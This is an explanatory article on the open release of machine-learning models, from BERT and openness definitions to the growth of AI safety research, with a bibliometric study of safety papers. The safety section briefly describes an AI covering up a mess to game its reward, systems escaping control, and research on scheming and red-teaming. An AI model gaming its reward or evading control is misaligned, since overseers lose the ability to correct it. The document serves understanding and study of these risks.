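# The AI safety movement and the open release of models in machine-learning research

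## Background: how machine-learning research came to share its work

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. Its researchers have long shared their work freely, starting with papers and later adding code and datasets. Since about 2018, many have also published trained models for anyone to download. Over much the same period, a movement formed around the worry that capable AI systems could do severe harm. The movement relies on published models, which outsiders can study, but it also makes the main argument against publishing the most capable ones.

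### Models, weights and access

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a question, and computes an output, such as an answer. It contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. A training program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

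Google's language model BERT is a useful example because its makers described it fully. Devlin, Chang and colleagues present two versions in *BERT* (2018), with 110 million and 340 million weights. They trained both on English Wikipedia, about 2.5 billion words, and a collection of books containing another 800 million. They picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the model to guess the originals from the words on either side. They also trained it to predict whether the second of two sentences had really followed the first. Neither task required labeling by hand, because the text already contained the right answers. Researchers call this broad first stage pre-training.

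Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. A researcher can turn BERT into a question-answering system by adding one small output layer and continuing the training on questions with known answers, which adjusts all the weights. The researcher then tests the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which everyone can compare models. One benchmark the BERT team used, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, holds 100,000 pairs of questions and answers. The model gets a question and a Wikipedia passage and must mark the words in the passage that answer the question.

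A developer can let other people use a model by putting its weights online or by offering access through an API (application programming interface). Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware, inspect it and fine-tune it for as long as they like. With an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and outside programs send requests and receive outputs. The developer can then log the requests, refuse some of them or switch the service off.

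### Free papers

Machine-learning researchers were sharing their work before any of these models existed, and the practice began with a dispute over journal subscriptions. Around 2000, the field's leading journal was *Machine Learning*, published by the Dutch company Kluwer. A yearly subscription cost universities $1,050 and individuals $120. Around that time, Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded a free competitor, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). Volunteers edited it, articles went online as soon as they were accepted, and authors kept their copyright. According to a 2001 Boston Globe article that JMLR reprints in its history, authors at *Machine Learning* could wait up to a year for publication and could not post their articles on their personal web pages.

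In October 2001, forty members of the older journal's editorial board announced their resignations in a letter that Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They argued that fifteen years earlier, when papers did not circulate easily, a commercial publisher had helped researchers by distributing them. Now that articles could be shared over the internet, they said, subscriptions cut the existing community off from a potentially much larger one of researchers worldwide, and none of the money reached the authors. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who two decades later became prominent for their warnings about advanced AI.

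Kluwer (2001) replied eleven days later that its journal had been the field's leading venue for fifteen years and rejected over 55% of submissions. Shai Ben-David, a board member who stayed, told the Globe that a journal with no page limit would always be tempted to accept a paper rather than reject it. By JMLR's own account, the free journal nonetheless soon became the field's flagship. MIT Press lost too much money on the printed edition, and the agreement ended in 2004.

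Researchers continued to oppose subscription journals after the dispute. When the publisher of *Nature* planned one for machine learning, several JMLR editors signed a protest in December 2017, and thousands of researchers pledged not to submit papers to it (AI News, *AI researchers boycott science journal*, 2018). By then they hardly needed a journal to reach readers, because they normally posted preprints, papers put online before peer review, on the free archive arXiv. One major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, also made every submission public during peer review.

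### Code, data and the trouble with checking

A free paper lets people read about a result but not repeat it, and the field had a poor record of making results repeatable. In *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (2007), Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues complained that few researchers published their software and that reviewers accepted papers with too little detail for anyone to replicate. They cited a survey of JMLR authors in which about a third said outright that the system in their paper was unavailable.

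"The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning", a 2007 paper by sixteen researchers, argued for publishing source code under licences that let others read, change and pass it on. Others could then check the results, compare methods fairly and find errors sooner. Researchers could build on a working program instead of rewriting it from a description, and people in other disciplines and in industry would adopt new methods faster. The paper conceded that hard evidence comparing open and proprietary software was extremely difficult to get, and it argued from moral, ethical and social grounds. It blamed the shortage of code largely on incentives, because a researcher who spent months polishing a program got no citation for it. Its remedy was a new section of the Journal of Machine Learning Research that would publish peer-reviewed software with a short article that others could cite.

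Data sharing was further along by then, though Sonnenburg and colleagues counted only a handful of public collections, such as the UCI Repository and a set of labelled images from Caltech. These few had an outsized influence. The pattern-recognition group at AT&T, for example, measured much of its progress by its algorithms' scores on two of the common datasets.

Twelve years later the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, tried to make checking results routine. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes what they did for the 2019 meeting. Authors had to fill in a checklist when they submitted a paper, indicating whether they had described the algorithm clearly, defined their measures and reported error bars. The conference expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented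 experiments with a new algorithm. The organisers also invited outsiders to pick an accepted paper and try to reproduce it. Participants from 73 institutions, many of them students doing a course project, claimed 173 papers to reproduce.

The code policy coincided with a rise in the share of papers that came with code, from less than half at the 2018 meeting to 74.4% in 2019. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence that the programme made the papers better, and only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Some answers were also odd, with researchers declaring for 36% of submissions that error bars did not apply to their results.

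A 2019 report by Raff, cited by Pineau and colleagues, indicates how much openness mattered for checking results. Raff found that 63.5% of the results in 255 papers could be replicated. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not answer. Some of that gap may be due to selection, since authors who trust their own results are probably quicker to reply. Even so, a difference that large suggests that the papers left out much of what a replicator needs.

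### Why share at all

Researchers usually give two reasons for these habits, and both appear in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). Openness spreads the benefits of research widely, and it speeds up science by letting researchers build on one another's work. The second reason also covers letting others check results. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a norm of sharing advances so that others can evaluate them and the whole field can move forward.

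Much of the leading work now came from private laboratories, which have commercial reasons to keep their code and data to themselves. Earlier that year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had argued that an open research culture gives these laboratories a social incentive to publish anyway.

Sharing papers and code helps other researchers less when models are large. Critics of the NeurIPS policy objected that some experiments, such as those behind BERT, need so much computing power that most researchers could not rerun them even with the code. Publishing the weights avoids this problem because the training, which takes the most computation, has already been done.

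### What people did with BERT

Google released BERT's code and trained weights in autumn 2018. In *Open Sourcing BERT*, Devlin and Chang (2018) wrote that anyone could now train a state-of-the-art question-answering system in about 30 minutes on one of Google's specialised cloud processors, or in a few hours on a single graphics card. They expected that most researchers who used BERT would never pre-train their own model.

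Pre-training needs billions of words, but the resulting weights can serve as the starting point for any number of tasks, each of which needs comparatively little data. The *BERT* team fine-tuned the same weights separately for eleven language tasks, one of which had only 2,500 training examples, and beat the best earlier result on all of them. The code to do the same was publicly available.

Within days of BERT's release, programmers at Hugging Face had converted its weights for use with a rival software library. By February 2019, according to EFF, the release had already set off "massive waves" of further research on language understanding. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of how BERT works.

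Many of those studies would have been impossible through an interface that returned only answers. Hewitt and Manning, for instance, recovered the grammatical structure of sentences from the lists of numbers that BERT computes for each word. Clark and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, small components that weigh how much each word should count in interpreting another, and found a single head that matched a rule-based program at working out which expressions refer to the same thing. Outsiders also documented failures that had not shown up in the benchmark scores. Rogers and colleagues report that BERT handles negation badly, that shuffling the words of a sentence could leave its predictions unchanged, and that swapping one name for another changed 85% of its answers on one task.

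The infrastructure for reuse grew out of the same release. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Hugging Face's online Hub began in 2019 as a way to distribute converted copies of BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. By 2025 the Hub held more than two million models. By the paper's count, which filters out many automatic downloads, a single version of BERT accounts for 2.9% of all downloads since mid-2020. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, still calls the Hub the primary destination for such models. Models on the Hub now form family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model, many of them made by independent developers.

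### How open the past really was

Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers or laboratories ever consistently published complete, runnable systems. Researchers often left out the models, data or source code needed for a straightforward replication, mostly for practical and commercial reasons, and they did so long before anyone argued for it on grounds of safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya use this history to show that researchers were already choosing what to release, when and to whom, not to argue for sharing less.

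A model can be open in some of its parts and closed in others. Even for BERT, the OSAI Index, a catalogue of model openness, lists the book collection from the training data as no longer available, so someone who wanted to repeat the pre-training on identical text would first have to find a copy elsewhere. The earlier period still compares well with later years on access to training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

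### Where the two trends meet

In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the habit of publishing models came into conflict with growing concern about what capable models might do. The conflict is greater over weights than over papers or code. Rebuilding a system from a paper takes skill, data and computing power, whereas anyone who downloads the weights has the working model, and nobody can recall the copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, use the term "access ratchet" to mean that access to a technology can widen but generally cannot be narrowed again. Outside researchers also need the weights to study how a model works and find out how it fails.

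## What it means for a model to be open

Developers call a model "open" when they have published anything from its weights alone to a full record of how they made it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, even if the training data and code stay private. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders use it through a hosted service or not at all. "Open-source model" is a stricter term, and people with decades of experience in open-source software disagree about what it should mean.

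### The parts of a release

A paper explains the ideas behind a model but leaves readers to build it themselves. Code reduces that work. Training code shows how the developer computed the weights, and inference code runs the finished model. Readers who also have the weights can run and alter the model if they have the hardware. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face points out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that consumer machines are unlikely to be able to run a large model. A model can therefore be free to download even though most people cannot run it.

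Researchers with access to a model's training data can search it for hate speech or private information, and they can look there for the source of a bias in the model's answers. Solaiman notes that nobody can replicate a model without all of its original training data, even if the developer has published everything else. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so that others can study how a model's abilities develop. The research collective EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia suite, along with tools for reconstructing the exact sequence of data each model was trained on.

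Outsiders can use evaluation results to compare models and challenge a developer's claims, but only if they know how the developer ran the tests. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) reports that spacing, punctuation and capital letters in a prompt can noticeably change a language model's score. Publishing the prompts therefore matters nearly as much as publishing the scores.

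A licence determines who may lawfully use, change and redistribute the other parts of a model release, but it adds no technical ability to do so. Each part can have its own licence or none.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Anyone who can send queries to a model can test how it behaves. An auditor needs the weights to find out which internal components produce that behaviour, and usually needs the training data to find out why training produced those components. An audit of the weights alone misses the filters, hidden instructions and monitoring that a commercial chatbot adds to the model. Basdevant and colleagues distinguish the model from the larger system for this reason, and they argue that safety depends on both.

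### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman arranges these choices along a gradient with six levels, based on models that developers announced between 2018 and 2022.

At the closed end of the spectrum, the developer controls everything, including whether anyone else knows the model exists. The public knew about Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher but could not use them. In such cases, people see only the samples the company has picked. Solaiman mentions demonstrations showing only animals or human silhouettes, which reveal little about how a system depicts people.

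In a staged release, the developer publishes the model in steps and uses the time between them to watch for misuse and study possible harms. It can delay or cancel the next step, but it cannot take back what it has already published. The best-known example is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019.

With hosted access, the developer runs the model and people use it through a website or chat program, as with the image generator Midjourney. They can do little more than type a request and look at the output. The developer can filter requests, replace the model or bar a user.

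API access makes systematic research easier, because outside programs can send the requests. The developer can log, refuse or cap requests and decide which functions to offer. Some APIs only let customers query the model, while others also let them fine-tune it. These controls make an API the usual basis for structured access, in which a developer lets others use a model on terms that it can tighten or withdraw. Outsiders sometimes learn more than the developer has disclosed. For example, researchers used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

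Once people can download a model, the developer loses most of this control. It can no longer see what they do with the model, and users can remove the content filters. The developer can still withhold the training data, attach a licence and vet the people who ask for the files. Vetting is unreliable because approved researchers can pass the weights on to colleagues, although Solaiman counts it as a useful barrier.

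A fully open release includes every component and basic documentation, and the developer cannot restrict who gets it. Solaiman's examples are EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which came with their training dataset, and BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in the BigScience project.

Staged release does not quite fit in line with the other five levels, because it is a schedule whose last step can fall anywhere on the gradient. Solaiman sorted models by their original method of release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. The steps between levels also differ greatly in size. A developer that moves from an API to a download can no longer withdraw the model, while one that moves from downloadable to fully open mainly gives up secrecy about its data and methods. The second move also carries some risk, since Solaiman warns that people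 can repurpose published training code and settings for harmful models.

A developer can also lose control of when its model is released, as happened with Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the company Stability AI. In 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version before releasing the weights. By Solaiman's account, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. She estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years, so the leak left almost no time for it. Stability AI already planned to release the weights publicly, so the leak only made them available sooner. A company that meant to keep its model closed would permanently lose control of it after a similar leak.

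### Two ways of defining openness

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that everyone have four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. People can exercise these freedoms only if they have what they need to modify the system, so the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model, and what the OSI calls "data information".

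Data information means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered them. It must also list the data that are publicly available or for sale and state where to get them. The same conditions apply to weights on their own, so a developer that publishes nothing else may not call them "open source weights" under the definition.

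Volunteers tested the definition on existing models, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI)'s *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results. Pythia passed, as did OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable legal terms, or both. BLOOM would probably pass if its makers changed its licence. Solaiman had put BLOOM at the fully open end of her gradient, which measures what outsiders can obtain and takes little account of what the licence permits. The OSI says that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems.

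In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people from companies, nonprofit laboratories and civil society for the Columbia Convening. The resulting framework, by Basdevant and colleagues, aims to describe openness without deciding what counts as open. It divides a model into datasets, code and weights, then subdivides each. Weights, for example, include the pre-trained model, its intermediate checkpoints and any fine-tuned versions. The framework also covers the hardware and software that run the model and the product that people use. It describes each component by how well the developer has documented it, what safeguards it has and which licence covers it.

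"Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models" deliberately gives no list of requirements. It records agreement that open weights do not necessarily make a model open source, and disagreement about which components a developer must share for a model to be called open source. Its authors included Stefano Maffulli, director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), and Yann LeCun, then at Meta. The OSI was publicly refusing to call Meta's models open source.

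The Columbia framework is more useful to a researcher choosing a model for an experiment, because a yes-or-no verdict does not tell them whether the checkpoints are available. Lawmakers, however, need to define which systems count as open source, because the EU's AI Act contains exemptions for them. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) makes this case and argues that a system either is open source or is not.

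*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report (Stinckwich, Wong et al., 2026), treats openness as a matter of degree. It recommends the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades releases in three classes. The lowest class covers the minimum that someone needs to use a model, and the highest requires all 15 listed components under open licences. These grades preserve most of the detail about a release and still give regulators a clear cutoff, although someone has to decide which class should qualify.

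### Must the training data be public?

The OSI's decision to accept a description in place of some of the data divided the open-source community. The OSI defends it partly on legal grounds. EU copyright law allows developers to train on protected material but not to redistribute it. Patients may agree to let a hospital train a model on their records without agreeing to have those records published. Copyright also differs between countries, so a developer that may lawfully use a dataset at home cannot promise that others may use it elsewhere. If the definition required all the data, the OSI argues, open-source AI would be limited to the few models that can be trained on freely shareable material.

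Its other argument is that developers normally modify a model by fine-tuning its weights, without using the original data, whereas programmers change conventional software by editing the source code. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a model than the data.

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, a post on the Software Freedom Conservancy's blog, Bradley Kühn (2024) replied that the public cannot reproduce such a system. He accused the OSI of fitting its definition to existing models because it saw no point in a definition that none of them could meet. He thought this helped companies that stood to profit from the label, and that the OSI should have issued recommendations until the field was better understood. Kühn did not claim to have the right rule, and he thought finding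 one could take at least a decade.

Other free-software groups have been stricter about data. The Free Software Foundation's *Free Software Supporter* (2024) announced that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data are also free. In slides for the 2025 developer conference FOSDEM, the foundation added that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. In the *General Resolution* (2025), members of Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used version of Linux, proposed keeping models out of the main part of its archive unless they came with the original training data and program. The proposer later withdrew the motion.

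The two sides are partly talking about different changes. Fine-tuning is enough to teach a model a new task or tone, but it does not dependably remove something the model has learned. If a dataset turns out to contain fraudulent material, or if people withdraw their consent, Basdevant and colleagues see no simple way to remove that information short of retraining the whole system. The public would need the data, or a very good substitute, to do that retraining. The OSI concedes that shareable data give users the best way to study a model.

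Kühn's charge that the OSI fitted its definition to commercial interests is harder to support, because most of the models that passed the trial came from nonprofit or research groups, and the well-known commercial releases from Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Mistral failed. The OSI has been less clear about how much data developers must share. The definition asks for descriptions and lists, but in the accompanying answers the OSI states that developers must share any data that others may freely copy and redistribute. This stricter requirement would address some of Kühn's objection, but it appears in those answers and not in the definition's list of required elements.

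### Openness and transparency

Openness concerns what outsiders can obtain and do, while transparency concerns what they can find out. A developer can provide either without the other. DeepMind published a long technical paper about Gopher, covering its training and its tendency to produce toxic or biased text, but nobody outside the company could use the model. Meta did roughly the reverse in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models with no public assessment against its own safety framework. For Llama 4, one of those models, the OSAI Index lists the training data only as a mix that includes publicly available material.

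Documentation and weights also let outsiders check different things. Readers of a report on a closed model mostly have to trust the developer's account, unless the developer gives independent testers access. People who download weights can run their own tests, but they cannot tell from the weights who labelled the training data or whether the developer had permission to use it. Transparency scores rate developers on such disclosures, so they can rank a closed model above one that anyone may download.

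### Hard cases

The table applies Solaiman's levels and the text of the OSI's definition to six releases. The OSI has not ruled on most of them.

| Model | What outsiders get | Level of access | Open source under the OSI definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Weights, under a licence with conditions | Downloadable | No: restrictive licence, vague data description |
| DeepSeek R1 | Weights, under the permissive MIT licence | Downloadable | No: too little information about the data |
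| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence | Downloadable | No: too little information about the data |
| Olmo (Ai2) | Weights, data, code and checkpoints | Fully open | Yes: an early version passed the trial |
| Closed model with customer fine-tuning | Altered behaviour, but no weights | API | No |
| Stable Diffusion just after the leak | Weights, without the developer's permission | Staged on paper, downloadable in practice | No |

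The word "open" misleads most easily when applied to DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss. Both have licences that the OSI accepts for ordinary software, so anyone may use, alter and sell versions of them, but the companies haven't published enough for outsiders to rebuild them. By contrast, Ai2's first OLMo release, in February 2024, included full datasets, training logs and more than 500 checkpoints.

A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can change how it behaves but cannot inspect it, move it to another computer, or keep it if the developer shuts the service down. When Stable Diffusion leaked, people who had the file could do all of these things, though Stability AI had not yet given them the right to. A definition of openness based on permissions is of little use in such a case, because what people can do depends on whether they have the weights.

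Llama's licence has caused the most public argument. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Everyone else must avoid the uses Meta forbids. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also denies people and companies based in the European Union the rights to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

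### The charge of open-washing

Critics use the term "open-washing" when a company presents a release as open source but withholds the freedoms that open source requires. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* criticised Llama 2 on these grounds, describing it as "resources available to some users under some conditions". Meta's licence broke the rule that open-source software licences may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. A year later, the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* repeated the criticism for Llama 3 and said that Meta was promoting the models falsely. Beyond reputation, the label has practical value where the law treats open-source AI more leniently.

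Restrictions with an ethical purpose fail the same test. "Responsible AI" licences forbid listed harmful applications, such as some kinds of surveillance. Slashdot reported in 2026 that the Free Software Foundation considers these licences unethical and nonfree (*Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*). A developer that tries to limit misuse through its licence gives up the open-source label, however much else it publishes.

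The usual reply is that researchers can do most of what they want with the weights alone, and the many studies of BERT's weights support this. Basdevant and colleagues say that published weights make it possible to adapt a model to other languages, study its internal workings and test how well its safety training holds up. Meta's user threshold affects only a handful of very large companies, and Meta explicitly allows developers to fine-tune Llama for languages it does not officially support if they follow the licence and the use policy.

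The reply is strong for research on finished models and weaker for research on training. Without the training data, outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model scored well on a benchmark because the data included the questions, or trace a behaviour to the texts that produced it. The LLM360 developers complained that partial releases force other teams to rediscover details that the original developer already knows. The usefulness of weights also does not answer the OSI's objection to the name, which rests on missing permissions and information.

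Whether a model can be downloaded affects the risk of misuse more than the terms of its licence do. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese researchers used its models for military purposes.

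## The AI safety movement and its growth inside machine learning

Members of the AI safety movement try to prevent severe harm from capable AI systems. They worry that people might misuse these systems, that the systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend (misalignment), and that people might lose the ability to correct or stop them. Researchers form the core of the movement, but it also includes campaigners, charities, company teams, government institutes and donors. Ahmed and colleagues (2023) call it an "epistemic community". According to Silva's summary of their account in *Whose Safety?* (2026), its members share a commitment to reducing long-term and catastrophic risk, use similar methods and draw on overlapping funding sources.

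Researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics study harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody is accountable. The field overlaps with AI safety, and researchers in the two fields have argued for years about which harms deserve attention first.

### From superintelligence to machine learning

The movement grew out of writing about machines far more intelligent than people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that such a machine could bring enormous benefit or catastrophe, so people should work out how to align it before anyone builds one. His best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips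 and which turns everything within reach into them. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic and expects that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction.

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good, made reducing risks from AI a long-term moral priority. Open Philanthropy, a foundation closely tied to effective altruism, became by far the largest charitable funder of safety research.

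In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors restated the worry in terms that machine-learning researchers could test. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a learning system could cause accidents, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal mentions only dirt (a negative side effect), or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owner can't check every decision it makes, which is the problem of scalable oversight. It has to try new behaviour without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

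Several research specialities developed from this agenda. Alignment researchers train systems to pursue the goals people intend. Control researchers look for ways to limit the damage if that training fails, and interpretability researchers examine what happens inside a model.

Much of this work took place at the companies building the most capable systems. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. Companies later used versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), applied alignment research helped bring the research and products of OpenAI and Anthropic to prominence. Because alignment training has a commercial use as well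 as a safety one, it is hard to tell how much of the research was due to the movement's worries.

### From open letters to paused training

The movement reached a wide public in 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2001 protest against subscription journals. Britain opened the first state AI safety institute that November, and a year later, in San Francisco, the United States launched an international network of such institutes.

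Developers published frameworks that name the capabilities at which they would add safeguards or stop. Silva finds that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Most contain no threshold for discrimination, but Nvidia's and Cohere's are exceptions. Nvidia's requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

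Roytburg and Miller observed in 2025 that the largest firms were still advancing towards human-level AI despite repeated appeals from leading scientists. In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" again raised the question of how fast to develop AI. From August to November laboratories announced pauses in training and delays to new models, though the timing alone does not show that the letter caused them.

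### Counting safety papers

The movement's visibility in politics is a poor measure of how far its concerns have spread among ordinary machine-learning researchers. Silva measured this directly in a November 2026 preprint with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute. They collected the main-track papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics and society. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained, only 2.5% of them from the ethics conferences.

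There were too many papers for anyone to read, so a language model sorted them using their titles and abstracts. In the first stage, it placed each paper in one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Silva told the model to put doubtful papers in ethics or safety, because a later stage could remove a misclassified paper but could not recover one that had been dropped. This left 5,202 ethics candidates and 3,172 safety candidates.

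In the second stage, a newer version of the model reread the candidates with longer instructions and examples of borderline cases. It classified each paper's safety or ethics concern as a side note, one of two equal goals or the main goal, and discarded papers where the concern was a side note. It also recorded each paper's subject, methods and evidence, and any harm to people mentioned in the abstract. This left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

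The number of safety papers accepted at the conferences rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The share is a better measure of growth than the count, because the conferences nearly tripled in size. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the count went from 160 to 580 and the share from 1.5% to 4.0%.

Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout and reached 1,213 in 2025, when safety papers overtook them by 69. The gap was wider at the seven general and language conferences, which had 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers. Almost all safety papers (97.1%) appeared at these conferences, so safety research has grown within the main venues of machine learning, whereas a third of ethics papers appeared at the three specialist conferences.

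### What the papers study

Interpretability is the subject of 761 of the 2,182 safety papers. Another 422 are about red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find ways to make it misbehave, and 398 are about alignment training. Together these three subjects make up 72% of the papers.

The topics of safety papers changed as chatbots spread. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of papers on understanding how models work fell from 55.9% to 32.5%, while the share on attacking, testing and constraining models grew from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the abstract theory of rational agents that many early safety researchers worked on, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Chatbots gave researchers a new, easily available target, and a person can publish an attack on one without holding any view about human extinction. The number of safety papers is therefore a poor guide to the number of people in the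 movement.

Few papers study the dangers the movement warns about most. Silva counted 14 papers on scheming and deception, 11 that evaluate dangerous capabilities, two on control and one on biological risk. These 28 papers are 1.3% of the total.

That figure is probably too low. The model gave each paper one main subject, so a paper that tries to get weapons advice out of a chatbot could count as red-teaming. Silva also left out workshops, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new test of dangerous capabilities might well appear. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which Silva cites, came out as a preprint. But even ten times as many papers would be only about an eighth of the total, so the main finding would still hold.

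The methods are even more uniform than the subjects. Of the safety papers, 93.8% use automated metrics, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Many papers use more than one method, and 37.6% analyse the internals of a model, which usually requires its weights. Only about 1% study people, 0.8% draw on systems in use and 0.4% audit one, so very little of this research follows what happens once people rely on a model.

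### How far to trust the count

Silva checked the labels by running a second model, from a different developer, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions to keep or drop a paper. On the filter for side notes, they agreed on 85% of papers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is much lower than the raw agreement because most papers pass the filter, so random guesses at the same rates would have matched roughly 70% of the time. Gwet's AC1, a measure that is more reliable when one answer dominates, was 0.79.

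One of the two authors then labelled the 131 cases in which the models disagreed and agreed with the study's label in 96. On the side-note filter, that author judged the study's model right in 29 of 34 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, and the models could both be wrong about some of those.

The weak filter has little effect on the trend's direction but a large effect on its apparent size. Silva reports that the unfiltered shares are about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the filtered ones in every year. Adding 1.5 points to both ends changes a rise from 0.5% to 6.4%, about thirteenfold, into a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, about fourfold. The rise in percentage points is the safer number to quote because it is 5.9 in both cases.

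Whether safety overtook ethics depends on how each is defined. Silva counts interpretability as safety whenever it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the researchers studied a toy model. Without interpretability, safety would have had about 865 papers in 2025, compared with 1,213 on ethics. The ethics total is open to a similar objection, since about 22% of it is privacy research, much of it technical.

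The authors also state that they set out to show that AI safety ignores harm to Black people, which gave them an interest in portraying the field as both dominant and narrow. They did specify what results would contradict each of their expectations. They also concede that their definitions put most research on social bias in the ethics class, which makes part of the result true by construction, so they added measures that do not depend on the class labels. Other researchers can't yet rerun the analysis, because the authors have promised to release the code and labels only after a venue accepts the paper.

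### Wider definitions, other totals

Silva deliberately used the definition of safety from company frameworks, which is narrower than most. Roytburg and Miller also counted robustness (the ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs) and every kind of explainability. Silva compared the two classifications on the papers they had in common and found that they mostly agreed about ethics but differed on safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, Silva's model put only 27.3% in that class and most of the rest in reliability or general machine learning.

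The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses an even wider definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research focused on making AI systems work in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers research on robustness, explainability and undesired bias, but not most privacy research. ETO states that no authoritative definition exists and that its numbers are estimates.

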